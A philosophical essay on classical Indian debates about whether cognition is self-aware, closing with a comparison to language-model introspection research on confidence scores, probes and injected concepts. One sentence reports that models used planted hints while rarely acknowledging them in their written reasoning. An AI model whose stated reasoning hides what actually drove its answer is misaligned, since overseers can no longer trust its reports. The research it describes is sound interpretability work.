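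As a last resort, the defender can appeal to subjective character. Kriegel holds that every experience occurs *for* someone, whatever it is an experience of. If the woman can recall this subjective character, she can recall something other than how the pot looked. Chaturvedi answers with an argument from the Śaiva philosopher Utpaladeva. A cognition of blue has to resemble its object and also differ from it. But subjective character is the same in every experience, so what the woman supposedly remembers is exactly like the subjective character of her present memory. She could not tell from the memory that it belonged to last week's seeing.

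A natural reply is that the earlier subjective character now appears to her as past. Chaturvedi objects that it did not appear as past when she had it, so a memory that presents it as past is inaccurate. But the pot did not look past when she saw it either, and nobody thinks that makes her memory of it false. Utpaladeva's argument still makes it hard to see what she would be recalling if she recalled only subjective character. The argument is less of a threat to Dignāga, because on his view the appearance through which a seeing presents itself includes the pot, and so is not the same in every cognition.

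### Cognitions that nobody remembers

Dignāga claims that every cognition is aware of itself, but people soon forget most of what they see. Even if his premises are true, they apply directly only to visual experiences that someone remembers. Kriegel tries to cover the rest by arguing that people could remember any conscious state. He means that nothing in the idea of such a state rules out remembering it, even if the person dies a moment later. Ganeri similarly suggests that people can remember any experience for at least a short time.

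Silins finds a logical mistake in the step from possible memories to actual awareness. Let *R* be "the woman remembers her seeing" and *A* be "she was aware of her seeing at the time". The argument then moves between four claims:

- It is impossible for *R* to be true and *A* false. This is premise 1, on its most plausible reading.
- *R* is possible. This is premise 2.
- Therefore *A* is possible. This follows.
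- Therefore *A* is true. This does not follow, but Kriegel needs it.

Silins compares the mistake to arguing that since everyone can be ticklish enough to laugh when tickled, everyone is now laughing. Kriegel avoids it with a stronger premise 1, that if the woman was not aware of her seeing, she could not possibly have remembered it. Silins replies that even if she was not aware of it, she could have been, and in that case she could have remembered it. His example is a man who leaves home with loud music in his earphones and misses a singing telegram outside his building. He cannot remember hearing it, but he could have remembered it if he had taken the earphones out.

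Kriegel could close the gap in the argument from memory by adding that her seeing would not have been the same experience without her awareness of it. But that is the constitutive view of self-awareness, and someone who already accepts it does not need the argument.

Silins also doubts that people could remember every conscious state. In a 1960 experiment by George Sperling, people saw three rows of four letters for 15 to 500 milliseconds. A tone then indicated which row to report. They could usually name three or four letters from that row, whichever it was, but not the letters in the other rows. If they consciously saw all twelve letters, they had an experience they could not remember in full. If they did not, they could report a row they had not been consciously aware of, which counts against premise 1. The second half of this dilemma is weaker, because naming letters a fraction of a second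 later may not be the kind of memory the argument is about. The first half does not affect Kriegel's claim that such memories are conceivable, but it does affect Ganeri's suggestion that people can remember any experience for a short time.

A defender might instead generalize from remembered seeings to forgotten ones, on the ground that they are the same kind of event. Silins thinks this sample is biased. If people remember only the experiences they were aware of, all the remembered ones will be of that sort, whatever the others were like. He compares the inference to concluding that all emeralds have been observed because all the observed ones have. Nyāya can explain the difference between the two groups by saying that a follow-up cognition revealed to the woman the seeings she remembers, and that many of the others had none.

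Memory is no better evidence that a cognition was *not* aware of itself. Silins considers using people's memories of being completely absorbed in an activity. The skateboarder Andrew Reynolds recalled that he heard none of the music playing at contests, only silence. But when an interviewer asked whether he blacked out during a run, he answered, "you know what you're doing". Such a memory would count against Dignāga only if the person recalled that awareness of the experience was missing, which is different from not recalling any such awareness.

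## Whether a cognition must itself be known, and whether that starts a regress

The memory argument leaves open whether the woman was aware of her seeing through the seeing itself or through a follow-up cognition. In verse 1.12 of the *Pramāṇasamuccaya*, Dignāga tries to rule out the follow-up cognition by arguing that if one cognition had to reveal another, the series would never end. Dharmakīrti also argues from a regress, but Kellner (2011), in *Self-awareness (svasaṃvedana) and infinite regresses*, distinguishes the two arguments by their starting points. Dignāga starts from the claim that a person must be aware of her cognition to remember it later, while Dharmakīrti starts from the claim that she must be aware of it to see anything.

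### Dignāga's regress: a mind that cannot move on

Dignāga takes two premises from the memory argument, that people can remember their cognitions and that nobody remembers what she has not experienced. He adds that people remember the further cognition that is supposed to reveal the first. Ganeri generalizes this to the premise that, for at least a short time after experiencing anything, a person can remember it. Suppose that no cognition reveals itself, and let *t1*, *t2* and *t3* be successive times.

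- At *t1* the woman sees the pot. She can later remember this seeing, so she must have been aware of it through a different cognition.
- At *t2* she has that second cognition, whose object is the seeing. She can later remember it too, so she must have been aware of it through yet another cognition.
- At *t3* she has this third cognition, whose object is the second. She can later remember it as well, so she needs a fourth.

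The same premises apply at every step, so the series never ends. Dignāga concludes that the woman's mind could never move from the pot to another object. But people do look at a pot and then at a cloth, so he infers that the seeing revealed itself at *t1*.

Ganeri compares Dignāga's regress argument with the Greek philosopher Zeno's argument that an arrow never reaches its target, because it must first cover half the distance, and before that a quarter, and so on. Zeno wrongly assumed that infinitely many distances cannot add up to a finite one. Ganeri thinks Dignāga makes a similar mistake only if a person can have infinitely many thoughts in a finite time, which is impossible if every cognition takes up at least one whole moment.

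Yet an endless series could still leave the woman time to see other things. She might see the pot at *t1*, become aware of that seeing at *t2*, see a cloth at *t3*, and only at *t4* become aware of the cognition she had at *t2*. To rule this out, Dignāga needs each cognition in the series to come directly after the one it reveals. Nyāya's own account of timing supports this requirement, because it holds that a cognition soon ends and the inner sense must perceive it at once. So if the series starts, Nyāya cannot easily explain how she could see the cloth.

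The regress depends on the premise that people can remember every cognition. In Hattori's translation, which Ganeri uses, Dignāga says that the second cognition "is [also] later recollected". If he means that people do remember every such cognition, he is wrong. If he means that they could, he has to infer from a merely possible memory that an awareness actually occurred. Ganeri's reconstruction relies on this inference at every step, and Silins criticizes the same inference in the memory argument.

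Ganeri looked for support in the seventeenth-century English philosopher John Locke, who held that a later person is the same as an earlier one if she can remember the earlier one's experiences. On that theory a person can remember all her experiences, since any she could not remember would not be hers. But Locke assumed that nobody can perceive without perceiving that she perceives, which is what Dignāga wanted to prove. Ganeri then considered a version on which the later person need only remember the same events. That condition is too weak to identify her with the earlier person, because someone can remember that a person on the train asked for coffee without having any reason to think she was that person. Ganeri abandoned the attempt but still thought the premise plausible.

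Ordinary experience supports the premise for only a few steps. A person may remember noticing at noon that she was hungry, which is a memory of a second cognition about a first. Hardly anyone remembers noticing that she had noticed it. Dignāga needs the premise to hold for the fourth cognition and the hundredth as well, but nobody has such memories to offer as evidence.

In *Buddhist Physicalism II*, Siderits presents a version that avoids this premise. It targets the Sautrāntika view that a person introspects a cognition by remembering it just after it has passed. On this view, the woman's first awareness of her seeing is already a memory. But she can remember only what she has experienced, so she must have been aware of the seeing earlier. That earlier awareness also came after the seeing, so it too was a memory and needed another before it, and she could never have a first awareness of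 her seeing.

Siderits thinks this argument may succeed against the Sautrāntika view. Nyāya can escape it by insisting that the follow-up cognition is a perception, not a memory. Kumārila also escapes it, because he says the woman infers her seeing. Siderits compares the inferred cognition to dark matter, which physicists have never observed directly but posit to explain what they do observe. This kind of inference does not require earlier awareness of the thing inferred.

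### Dharmakīrti's regress: a pot that never appears

Dharmakīrti states his premise in verse 1.54 of the *Pramāṇaviniścaya* ("Ascertainment of the Means of Knowledge"). As Watson (2013), in *Light as an Analogy for Cognition in Buddhist Idealism (Vijñānavāda)*, translates it, a person's seeing of a thing "cannot be established" unless she perceives her cognition of it. The regress follows in five steps:

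1. The woman sees the pot only if she perceives her seeing.
2. Suppose that she perceives her seeing through a second cognition.
3. The second cognition has the seeing as its object, so by the same rule she perceives the seeing only if she perceives the second cognition.
4. To perceive the second cognition she needs a third, to perceive the third she needs a fourth, and so on without end.
5. Therefore she never sees the pot.

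Dignāga and Dharmakīrti draw different consequences from the regress that starts if every cognition must be known by another. In Dignāga's version, a woman who looks at a pot sees it but can never see anything else, because an endless series of cognitions follows, each knowing the one before. In Dharmakīrti's version, a cognition reveals its object only if it is known by another cognition that meets the same condition, so she does not see even the pot. In Siderits's reconstruction, Dharmakīrti adds that people try to get things only when they are aware of them, so all purposeful action would cease.

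If the woman's seeing perceives itself, she meets the condition in step 1 as soon as she sees, and needs no second cognition.

### How Nyāya stops both series

Nyāya can stop Dignāga's series at *t2*. The follow-up cognition makes the woman aware of her seeing, but nothing has to make her aware of the follow-up cognition. If nothing does, she cannot remember it, so there is no memory that requires a third cognition to explain it. Resnick (2024), in *nyaya and regress*, quotes the Sanskrit scholar Shrinivasa Varakhedi, who says that for Nyāya a second cognition grasps the first, but no third has to grasp the second unless the person wants it to. Varakhedi is discussing how people verify that a cognition is true, but the same answer applies to how they know that it has occurred.

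Dharmakīrti's series does not stop at a second cognition that the woman does not perceive. By his rule, such a cognition would fail to reveal her seeing, and without perceiving her seeing she would not see the pot. Nyāya therefore has to reject the rule from the start and say that her seeing reveals the pot whether or not she ever perceives the seeing. On this view, she sees the pot at *t1*, and no later cognition can change that.

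Silins mentions a middle course taken by the present-day philosopher David Rosenthal, who holds that a mental state is conscious only if its subject is aware of it, but that this awareness need not itself be conscious. The woman's seeing would be conscious because of a second state, which could remain unconscious, so she would not need a third. Dharmakīrti could ask why an unperceived second state can reveal the seeing if an unperceived seeing cannot reveal the pot. Rosenthal would have to explain this difference, but Nyāya would not, because it allows an unperceived cognition to reveal its object in both cases.

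Ganeri objects to Dignāga on other grounds, arguing that even if the series starts, it ends as soon as one cognition in it reveals itself, and that cognition need not be the first. He describes a walker whose legs gradually begin to ache while he is deep in conversation, and who notices the pain only when the talk lapses. Ganeri suggests that the walker was in pain all along without being aware of it, but that once he is aware of the pain, he is also aware of being aware of it. The regress would then show at most that some higher-order cognition, one that has another cognition as its object, is aware of itself. The same holds for Dharmakīrti's regress, since a second cognition that perceived both the seeing and itself would satisfy his rule.

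René Descartes, whom Ganeri quotes, denied that there is any such break in the series, writing that a first thought differs from the awareness of it no more than this second thought differs from a third. As Ganeri says, this does not refute the weaker conclusion, because Descartes asserts the uniformity without arguing for it. The weaker conclusion would still be a problem for Nyāya philosophers. They deny that any cognition is aware of itself, on the general ground that an object must differ from the cognition that grasps it. One self-aware cognition anywhere in the series would refute that argument, and they would then need a special reason to deny that the woman's seeing is self-aware. They can avoid this problem by accepting that the last cognition in the series is not known.

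### Seeing a pot and establishing that one has seen it

The word "established" in Dharmakīrti's premise can mean two things. Matsuoka takes the verse, as Śāntarakṣita later uses it, to mean that one can establish an object as perceived only when one perceives the cognition of it. On this reading, the premise is about what the woman needs to be sure that she has seen a pot. Nyāya can agree that she needs to know of her seeing.

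This reading does not lead to a regress. She needs a second cognition to establish that she has seen the pot, but she would need a third only if she also had to establish that she was aware of seeing it. Similarly, a clerk who has to show that a letter arrived needs an entry in the register, but not another entry recording that he made the first.

Dharmakīrti's regress requires the stronger claim that the pot does not appear to the woman at all unless she perceives her seeing. According to Watson, Dharmakīrti defends this claim by arguing that a cognition nobody perceives cannot lead to conceptual judgement, speech or bodily action. Kellner objects that this argument assumes what he has to prove.

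Suppose the woman sees the pot, says "there it is", and reaches for it. A Nyāya philosopher can say that the seeing, together with her wish to have the pot, made her speak and reach. Dharmakīrti says the seeing could have done this only because she perceived the seeing itself. Her words and movements fit both accounts, so Dharmakīrti needs a reason why an unperceived seeing would have no effects. He cannot answer that such a seeing would show her nothing, because that is the claim he set out to support. Kellner's objection is therefore justified unless Dharmakīrti has some further reason.

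Lo replies to both Kellner and Ganeri in *On the Argument of Infinite Regress in Proving Self-awareness* (2018), drawing on Dharmakīrti and his commentators. Lo finds two regresses in Dignāga's text. In the first part of verse 1.12, Dignāga says that a series of separate cognitions would have no end, and he brings in memory only afterwards, in his commentary. Lo traces the regress that Dharmakīrti uses twice in the *Pramāṇavārttika* to the first of these. If that is right, Dharmakīrti was developing a line of thought already in Dignāga. But an older origin does not make the premise more credible. A successful answer to Kellner also has to explain, without assuming that cognitions are self-aware, why a seeing must be perceived before it can present a pot.

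Siderits tries to derive the premise from the twofold appearance. Dignāga's school holds that the object-appearance and the cognition's own appearance are really one thing, so cognizing the first is also cognizing the second. The woman then could not be aware of the pot-appearance without being aware of her seeing. Siderits objects that this awareness might not be enough for Dharmakīrti's purposes. Mount Everest is called Sagarmatha in Nepali and Zhumulangma in Chinese, so someone who sees Sagarmatha also sees Zhumulangma, but she may not know that it is Zhumulangma. Similarly, the woman might cognize what is in fact her seeing without recognizing it as a seeing.

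The comparison bears on the step about action. Siderits points out that people act on what they see only when they bring it under a suitable concept. Someone who sees a patch of blue will not go to the freezer unless she takes it to be blueberry ice cream. If Dharmakīrti requires a conceptual awareness of the pot, he cannot assume that a conceptual awareness of the seeing comes with it, just as the climber can use one name for the mountain without knowing the other. Siderits concludes that the regress never begins.

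A follower of Dharmakīrti can reply that reflexive awareness was never supposed to be conceptual, so it does not matter whether the woman recognizes her seeing as a seeing. This reply protects the doctrine but makes the regress argument unnecessary. If cognizing the pot-appearance is the same as cognizing the seeing, then the seeing is already aware of itself and no second cognition is needed. The realists do not accept this identity, since they reject inner appearances.

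### Necessary co-apprehension

In the first half of verse 1.54, Dharmakīrti gives the argument from necessary co-apprehension, which says that blue and the cognition of blue are not different because people necessarily apprehend them together. Śāntarakṣita spells out the underlying principle that if cognizing one thing is always also cognizing another, the two are the same. Both philosophers use the example of a man whose faulty vision shows him two moons. He cannot see one without the other because there is only one moon.

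This argument assumes what Nyāya denies, so it cannot supply what the regress lacked. If the woman never apprehends blue without apprehending her cognition of it, she never sees the pot without perceiving her seeing. But according to Nyāya, she apprehends the pot first and her seeing later, if at all. Dharmakīrti needs his rule about perceiving one's seeing, stated in the second half of the verse, to show that the co-apprehension in the first half is necessary. He therefore cannot use co-apprehension to support the rule.

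Even if people always apprehend the two together, they might still be two. Nobody can watch one person buy a pot without watching another sell it, yet the buyer and the seller are different people. The moon example is convincing because everyone already knows from other evidence that there is a single moon, whereas in the case of blue, whether there is one thing or two is the very point in dispute.

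Watson notices a related awkwardness in the argument, which begins with two things, as the word "together" implies, and ends with one. Dharmakīrti can answer that he talks of two things only because his opponent does, and stops doing so once he has reached his conclusion. He is entitled to argue from his opponent's assumptions, but he then has to show that they lead to a problem, and a realist can accept that two different things always appear together.

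Kumārila gave four arguments for the opposite conclusion, that an object and the cognition of it are different. Matsuoka sets them out and presents evidence that Dharmakīrti was answering them, although Umbeka thought Kumārila was answering Dharmakīrti. Kumārila's first argument is that people do not perceive the cognition when they perceive a colour, but this only asserts his side of the dispute. A more useful argument is that people do not perceive an object and its cognition as identical. His example is one person's cognition of another person's mind.

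This example can serve as a counterexample to the argument from co-apprehension. Suppose the woman is aware of her brother's grief. By Dharmakīrti's rule, she cannot apprehend the grief without apprehending her awareness of it. But the grief belongs to her brother, so it is not identical with her awareness, even though she necessarily apprehends them together. Dharmakīrti could reply that she directly apprehends only a likeness of grief within her cognition. He would then have shown at most that a cognition is identical with its own contents. The brother's grief would still be separate from her cognition, as a realist believes the pot to be.

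Kumārila also appealed to memory. His predecessor Śabara had said that a person sometimes remembers having cognized something but not what it was. If so, one can at least remember a cognition apart from its object. Śāntarakṣita answered that such a person still remembers grasping *something*, because nobody remembers a cognition as blank as a clear crystal. His reply fits the case well, since someone who says "I saw something on that shelf" mentions an object, if only vaguely. It shows that people cannot remember a seeing without any object, but not that the seeing and its object are one.

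### Whether a light must be seen to show other things

Jayanta reports a version of the idealist's argument that does not rely on action or co-apprehension. If a blue pot were outside the mind, the idealist says, a woman looking at it would have to grasp her cognition before she could grasp the pot. Anything she grasped would have a form, so her cognition would have one too. But everyone agrees that she is aware of only one blue form, and if that form belongs to her cognition, none is left for an external pot. To support the first step, the idealist argues that people cognize things only if they cognize their cognition, just as they see things by a lamp only if they see the lamp.

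Watson shows that the Sanskrit word for light, *prakāśa*, makes the step from "cognition is a light" to "cognition must appear" look easier than it is. The word can mean something that makes other things appear or something that itself appears, so the argument may change the word's meaning between premise and conclusion. Nyāya accepts that cognition is *prakāśa* in the first sense but denies that it is in the second. It compares cognition to the eye, which makes other things visible without itself being seen.

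John Taber, a historian of Indian philosophy whom Watson quotes, argues that the comparison fails even for lights. People constantly see things by sunlight without seeing the sun. At night they see the moon by sunlight while the earth blocks their view of the sun.

Watson considers three responses to Taber. One is to accept the objection, in which case the idealist's example shows only that a person *can* see a light when she sees what it illuminates, but the idealist needs to show that she *must* see it.

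The next response is that a light must shine, even if nobody sees it. Other things can be left in the dark because they are too far from a lamp or behind a wall, but a lamp cannot be far from itself or behind a wall from itself. A wall may still hide the lamp from an observer. A cognition, however, is both what shines and the observer, and nothing can come between it and itself, so a cognition that shines must appear to itself. Watson adds that nobody could give an example other than cognition of something that both illuminates and observes, because only cognition observes.

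This defence avoids Taber's counterexample but adds an assumption that Nyāya will reject. The woman's cognition observes the pot, but it does not follow that it observes everything present to it without obstruction, including itself. Nothing comes between an eye and itself, yet the eye does not see itself. The lack of an independent example also matters more than Watson allows, because Dignāga's own tests require one. Dignāga's follower may be right that only cognition observes itself, but then the comparison with light is no evidence that it does.

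Watson's last response changes what counts as the light. Many Sanskrit authors distinguished a flame from the light that spreads from it, and Vācaspati held that the spreading light, not the flame, illuminates an object. These authors also thought that the spreading light is visible and that the power of sight travels outward from the eye. The woman's sight would therefore meet the light in front of the pot, and she would have to see this light before she saw the pot. A hidden sun is then no counterexample, since its light still lies between her and the things it illuminates.

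This convincingly explains why the idealist chose his example. In another part of his book, Jayanta says that people grasp the sunlight on a pot before they grasp the pot. That explains why he attacked the idealist's argument at length but never disputed its claim about lamps, only whether cognition resembles them. But the explanation no longer works as a defence of the argument, because it depends on a mistaken theory of vision. Light crossing clear air in front of a viewer is invisible unless dust scatters some of it towards her eyes. The light that reaches her eyes from the pot enables her to see the pot, and she does not have to see that light first.

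### Unnoticed perception and blindsight

Without support from co-apprehension or light, Dharmakīrti's premise has to be defended on its own, and everyday life seems to offer counterexamples. A woman walking home deep in conversation steps over a puddle. A minute later a friend asks her about it, and she has no idea what he means. She must have seen the puddle in some way, or she would have stepped in it, but she seems not to have been aware of seeing it. Ganeri wrote in 1999 that virtually nobody still believed that people are necessarily aware of their own thoughts, because of evidence about unconscious mental activity and about the thoughts of animals and infants.

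Blindsight is a more dramatic case. Some people with damage to the visual area at the back of the brain say they see nothing in part of their visual field. When an experimenter asks them to guess where a spot of light is in that area, or which way a line slopes, they often guess far better than chance. Something in them registers the light and guides their answers, although they are aware neither of the light nor of seeing it.

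If a cognition guides these guesses, then Dharmakīrti was wrong to say that an unperceived cognition cannot affect speech or action. He can reply that what guides them is not a cognition, since all the schools take a cognition to be an event of being aware of something, and the patient insists that she is aware of nothing there. A distinction Silins makes in discussing experiments on briefly flashed letters supports this reply. Unconscious processing in a person's visual system does not guarantee that the *person* has perceived anything, even unconsciously. Her brain may use information from the light much as it uses information from the inner ear to keep her upright.

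For the same reason, blindsight supports Nyāya less than it first seems to. Nyāya needs a case in which the pot appears to the woman although she is unaware of seeing it. People with blindsight lack awareness of both the object and the seeing, which is, if anything, what Dharmakīrti would expect. But his opponents can explain this too, since a person who doesn't consciously see the object has no conscious seeing to perceive afterwards.

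The walk home is a better test, because the woman's sight is normal and she may well have been conscious of the puddle. A defender of reflexive awareness can reply that being aware of something takes less than noticing it. To notice something, a person has to attend to it and usually classify it, and she can then report it. Someone reading in a kitchen may not notice the refrigerator's hum until it stops, and may then realize that she had been hearing it for some time. The silence would not have struck her as a change if the hum had made no difference to her experience. The defender can say that the walker was likewise aware of the puddle, and of seeing it, without noticing either.

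The refrigerator example is good evidence that people can be aware of a *sound* without noticing it, but not that the reader was also aware of her *hearing*. A Nyāya philosopher can say that she heard the hum all along and perceived her hearing only when the hum stopped. The distinction between awareness and noticing shows that a reflexive awareness could exist unnoticed, but gives no reason to think that one does.

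Pain complicates Ganeri's example of the aching legs. Jayanta held that pleasure and pain, unlike cognitions, are by nature felt, so a person has to perceive them. He denied that they perceive themselves and held that a later cognition perceives them. This does not start a regress, because the later cognition is not itself a pleasure or a pain and can go unperceived. But since he thought pain must be felt, he could not easily accept a pain that the walker does not feel at all. He would do better to say that the walker's legs were strained and that the pain began when the conversation lapsed. Unnoticed seeing is the clearer example for Nyāya, since seeing does not obviously have to be felt.

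Descartes faced a similar problem when the theologian Antoine Arnauld objected that an infant in the womb has the power of thought but is not aware of it. Descartes replied that the infant is immediately aware of its thoughts but does not remember them afterwards. A follower of Dignāga could likewise say that the woman was aware of seeing the puddle, but that the awareness left no lasting trace. Nothing she reports later could prove or disprove this.

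Introspecting while we see cannot settle the matter either. Silins observes that whenever we introspect our conscious states, we naturally find only states of which we are aware, just as someone who opens a refrigerator to check whether the light is always on will find it on. He adds that the more a defender of reflexive awareness insists that it is neither active nor reflective, the harder it becomes to show by introspection that anyone ever has it.

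## One-pass and separate-monitor designs for machine self-knowledge

Researchers can study a language model, a program that produces text, without relying on introspection. They can record and alter the intermediate steps of its computation, including those its output doesn't mention, and so find out where its reports about itself come from.

A machine's reports about its own computation can come from two kinds of design. In a one-pass design, the computation that produces an answer also produces information about itself. In a separate-monitor design, a second computation takes the first one, or a record of it, as input and reports on it. The one-pass design resembles Dignāga's reflexive awareness, and the separate monitor resembles Nyāya's follow-up cognition. This comparison is an interpretation of the experiments below, which researchers designed to answer other questions.

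### How a language model computes an answer

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates them in a series of layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes this list as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. At the first layer, the list encodes little more than which token is at that position. After the last layer, a fixed matrix turns the list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The scores are converted to probabilities, which a program uses to pick the next token.

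Suppose the text is "What is the capital of Australia? Answer:". At the colon, the model might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.8 and "Sydney" 0.15. If the program picks "Canberra", it adds the word to the text, and the model computes a new list of activations for that word, from the first layer to the last. Researchers call each run through the layers a forward pass. A pass can use activations from earlier tokens, through a mechanism called attention, but cannot change them.

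Information therefore moves upward through the layers and forward through the text. Layer 30's output can reach layer 31 and above, at the same token or at later ones. It can reach layer 30 or below only through the words the program picks.

### Three ways to get a confidence score

A user who wants to know how sure the model is about Canberra can read the 0.8 directly from the pass that produced the answer. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, credits Kadavath and colleagues (2022) with showing that such probabilities are fairly well calibrated in larger models when the answer options appear in the right format. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of 0.8, about 80% of them are correct. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict whether they knew an answer.

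This is the closest of the three to reflexive awareness. The 0.8 is a feature of the same computation that favoured "Canberra", just as Dignāga's two appearances are features of one cognition. But the user reads the number, and the model may make no further use of it. A Nyāya philosopher could accept that the pass has this feature and still say that nothing knows of it until someone looks at the number.

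The user can instead add "How confident are you?" to the text and let the model process the written answer. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied where this rating comes from. They gave Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, trivia questions with its own answers, each followed by a line break and a request for a rating. The activations at the line break could not reflect the request, because later text cannot affect earlier activations. If the model computed its confidence only when asked, altering those activations should hardly have changed the rating.

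When the researchers added a pattern typical of high confidence at the line break, the model's rating rose, and a low-confidence pattern lowered it. They also took the line-break activations from a question with a low rating and put them into one with a high rating. The rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. In another test, blocking the step that produces the rating from reading the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did, whereas blocking it from reading the line break changed about 21%. The model had evidently computed much of its assessment before anyone asked for it.

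The assessment also reflected more than the answer's probability. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in the ratings, while the line-break activations explained 38%. Altering the activations at the colon from which the model produces its answer did not affect the rating.

This order is closer to Nyāya's account than to Dignāga's, because the assessment comes in a separate step just after the answer, and the reported rating comes later still. Citsukha's objection that the earlier cognition would have vanished does not apply, because the earlier activations remain available while the model processes the text.

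The assessment nevertheless differs from a follow-up cognition in what it is about. The researchers fed the answer back to Gemma as text, which they point out gives the same activations as if the model had just produced it. The activations would also be the same if a user had typed the answer. So the assessment in the line-break activations applies to whatever answer is in that place, whoever wrote it, whereas Nyāya's inner sense perceives only a person's own cognitions.

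A different model making a second pass has the first model's words but not its activations, so it can only infer the confidence behind the words. This resembles Kumārila's account. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a man whose temperature someone takes while he sleeps. When he wakes, he can learn that he has a fever by reading the thermometer, but so can anyone else who reads it.

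A model's written reasoning may also be a poor basis for inference. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers planted hints in a question. The models used the hints but acknowledged them in their written reasoning in only a minority of cases.

The user's remaining option is to train a probe, a small separate program that reads the model's activations. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, used probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly before it had produced any answer. If *h* is the list of activations at the end of the question, their main type of probe computes

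*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*).

The probe multiplies each activation by a weight in *w*, adds the results and a constant *b*, and uses the function σ to turn the total into a probability. The researchers set the weights by training the probe on questions for which they already knew whether the model's answer was right.

Like a follow-up cognition, the probe has another computation as its object, but it is not part of the model, and the model's answer does not depend on it. In Nyāya, the seeing and the perception of the seeing belong to the same self, so a probe is more like the advanced meditators in Śāntideva's poem who can see other people's minds.

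| Source of the confidence score | What it reads | Closest Indian account | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | A feature of the pass that produced the answer | Reflexive awareness | Someone outside the model reads it |
| Rating from a second pass by the same model | Activations at and after the written answer | Follow-up cognition | It assesses any answer in that place |
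| Rating from another model | The written words | Kumārila's inference | It is about another system |
| Probe | The model's activations | Follow-up cognition | It is not part of the model |

All four scores concern whether the answer is correct, whereas the Indian dispute was about how a person knows that a cognition has occurred. Confidence scores illustrate the designs well, but testing whether a model can detect something happening in its own activations comes closer to the original question.

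### Whether one pass can inform on itself

Whether a one-pass design violates the anti-reflexivity principle, that nothing can act on itself, depends on what counts as one thing. Layer 40 can read what layer 37 wrote and add information about it, and a later layer can use that information to select a word. No layer reads its own output, but the pass as a whole produces information about itself, just as a doctor can treat herself by bandaging her knee with her hand.

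The narrower version of the Madhyamaka argument, which concerns momentary things without parts, therefore survives. A forward pass has many parts and takes time, so it is not a counterexample. It does not establish Dignāga's view either, because his followers could count the whole pass as one self-aware cognition, while a Nyāya philosopher could count each layer as a separate cognition, with later ones knowing earlier ones. They would agree about every number in the machine and disagree only about how many cognitions it contains.

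The last layer's output goes only to the matrix that scores the tokens, and no layer receives it as input, even at later tokens. Later passes therefore cannot access the exact 0.8 for "Canberra". This does not fully explain why Gemma's ratings differ from its probabilities, because the layers just below the last one contain much of the same information, which later passes can access.

Valitutti and Trautteur (2017), in *Providing Self-Aware Systems with Reflexivity*, faced the same difficulty in designing a program that processes its own processing. They thought it paradoxical for the observer and the observed to be the same thing, so they used two processes that run in step. Their system modifies an interpreter, the program that executes other programs. At each step it executes an instruction, retrieves its code, and executes it again in a second process, which also inspects the program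 as a whole. They call the result "reflexivity", but the second process is a separate monitor that follows each step of the original almost immediately, much as Nyāya's inner perception follows a judgement.

### Why an unmonitored monitor starts no regress

Dharmakīrti's regress argument depends on the premise that a cognition must be known before it can reveal its object. A probe works without meeting this condition. It multiplies the model's activations by its weights and outputs a number about the model, whether or not a second probe reads the first, so a chain of monitors can end at any point. An engineer can check the probe's accuracy by testing it on questions with known answers, without attaching another probe for every use.

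Dharmakīrti could reply that his claim was about objects appearing to someone, not about numbers. The probe shows only that an unmonitored process can carry information about another process. This is enough for Nyāya to stop a regress of information, but it does not refute Dharmakīrti's claim.

The amount of computation another monitor needs depends on how much of the original computation it repeats. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models Ashuach and colleagues studied, has about 8 billion weights, so a pass over one token takes roughly 8 billion multiplications. A simple probe that reads the model's 4,096 activations at one layer needs only 4,096 multiplications, about two million times fewer, although someone must first collect graded answers to train it. A second pass over the written answer takes about as much computation per token as the first, unless the system saves the earlier activations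 and processes only the new words.

Valitutti and Trautteur's monitor executes every instruction a second time and adds the work of inspection, and they call efficiency a crucial issue. If a second monitor duplicated the whole arrangement, each original instruction would run four times, and a third would raise that to eight. Because each step must wait for its monitor, a program with infinitely many monitors would never reach its second instruction. Dignāga's regress would stall a mind in the same way, but the machine does not require an endless series of monitors.

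### Detecting an injected concept

In experiments first published in 2025, Lindsey tested whether models can report on activations that he had altered. To get a pattern for the concept of bread, he recorded a model's activations as it was about to respond to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, added such a pattern to its activations at a chosen layer, and asked whether it detected an injected thought.

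Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and named the right concept in about 20% of trials when the injection was made at the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. The standard versions of the models gave essentially no false reports, with none in 100 trials without an injection. The injections also did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so they had not simply made it more agreeable.

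Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported the injection before it mentioned the concept. Without this rule, the model could have written about bread, read its own words, and inferred the injection from them. The rule makes the experiment much better evidence of self-detection than an ordinary conversation, in which a model may be repeating what people have written about their own minds. Still, with a success rate of 20%, most attempts failed. In one failure, Lindsey injected the concept of an ocean, and the model added that "the ocean remains calm" after denying that it had detected anything.

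*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how Gemma 3 27B detects injections. Some components in later layers promote the answer "no" by default. An injection activates other components in the layers just after it, and these suppress the ones that promote "no". Gemma thus detects the injection within a single pass, using later layers that respond to earlier ones. A version of Gemma without the final stages of training reported detecting something in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was an injection.

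Detecting an injected concept and naming it depended on largely different mechanisms. When the researchers removed the activation pattern that leads Gemma to refuse requests, it reported an injection in 63.8% of trials that had one and 7.3% of trials that did not. It also named the right concept in only 24.1% of the trials with an injection. Gemma could therefore detect an injection without identifying the concept. This resembles Śabara's case of a person who remembers having cognized something but not what it was.

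Lindsey also tested whether a model could distinguish its own answer from a substituted one. He showed it a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and replaced its response with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called the word an accident. When he added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations before the replaced response, Opus 4.1 more often said it had intended the word. Adding the pattern only after the response had no such effect. The model's reply therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as on the written conversation.

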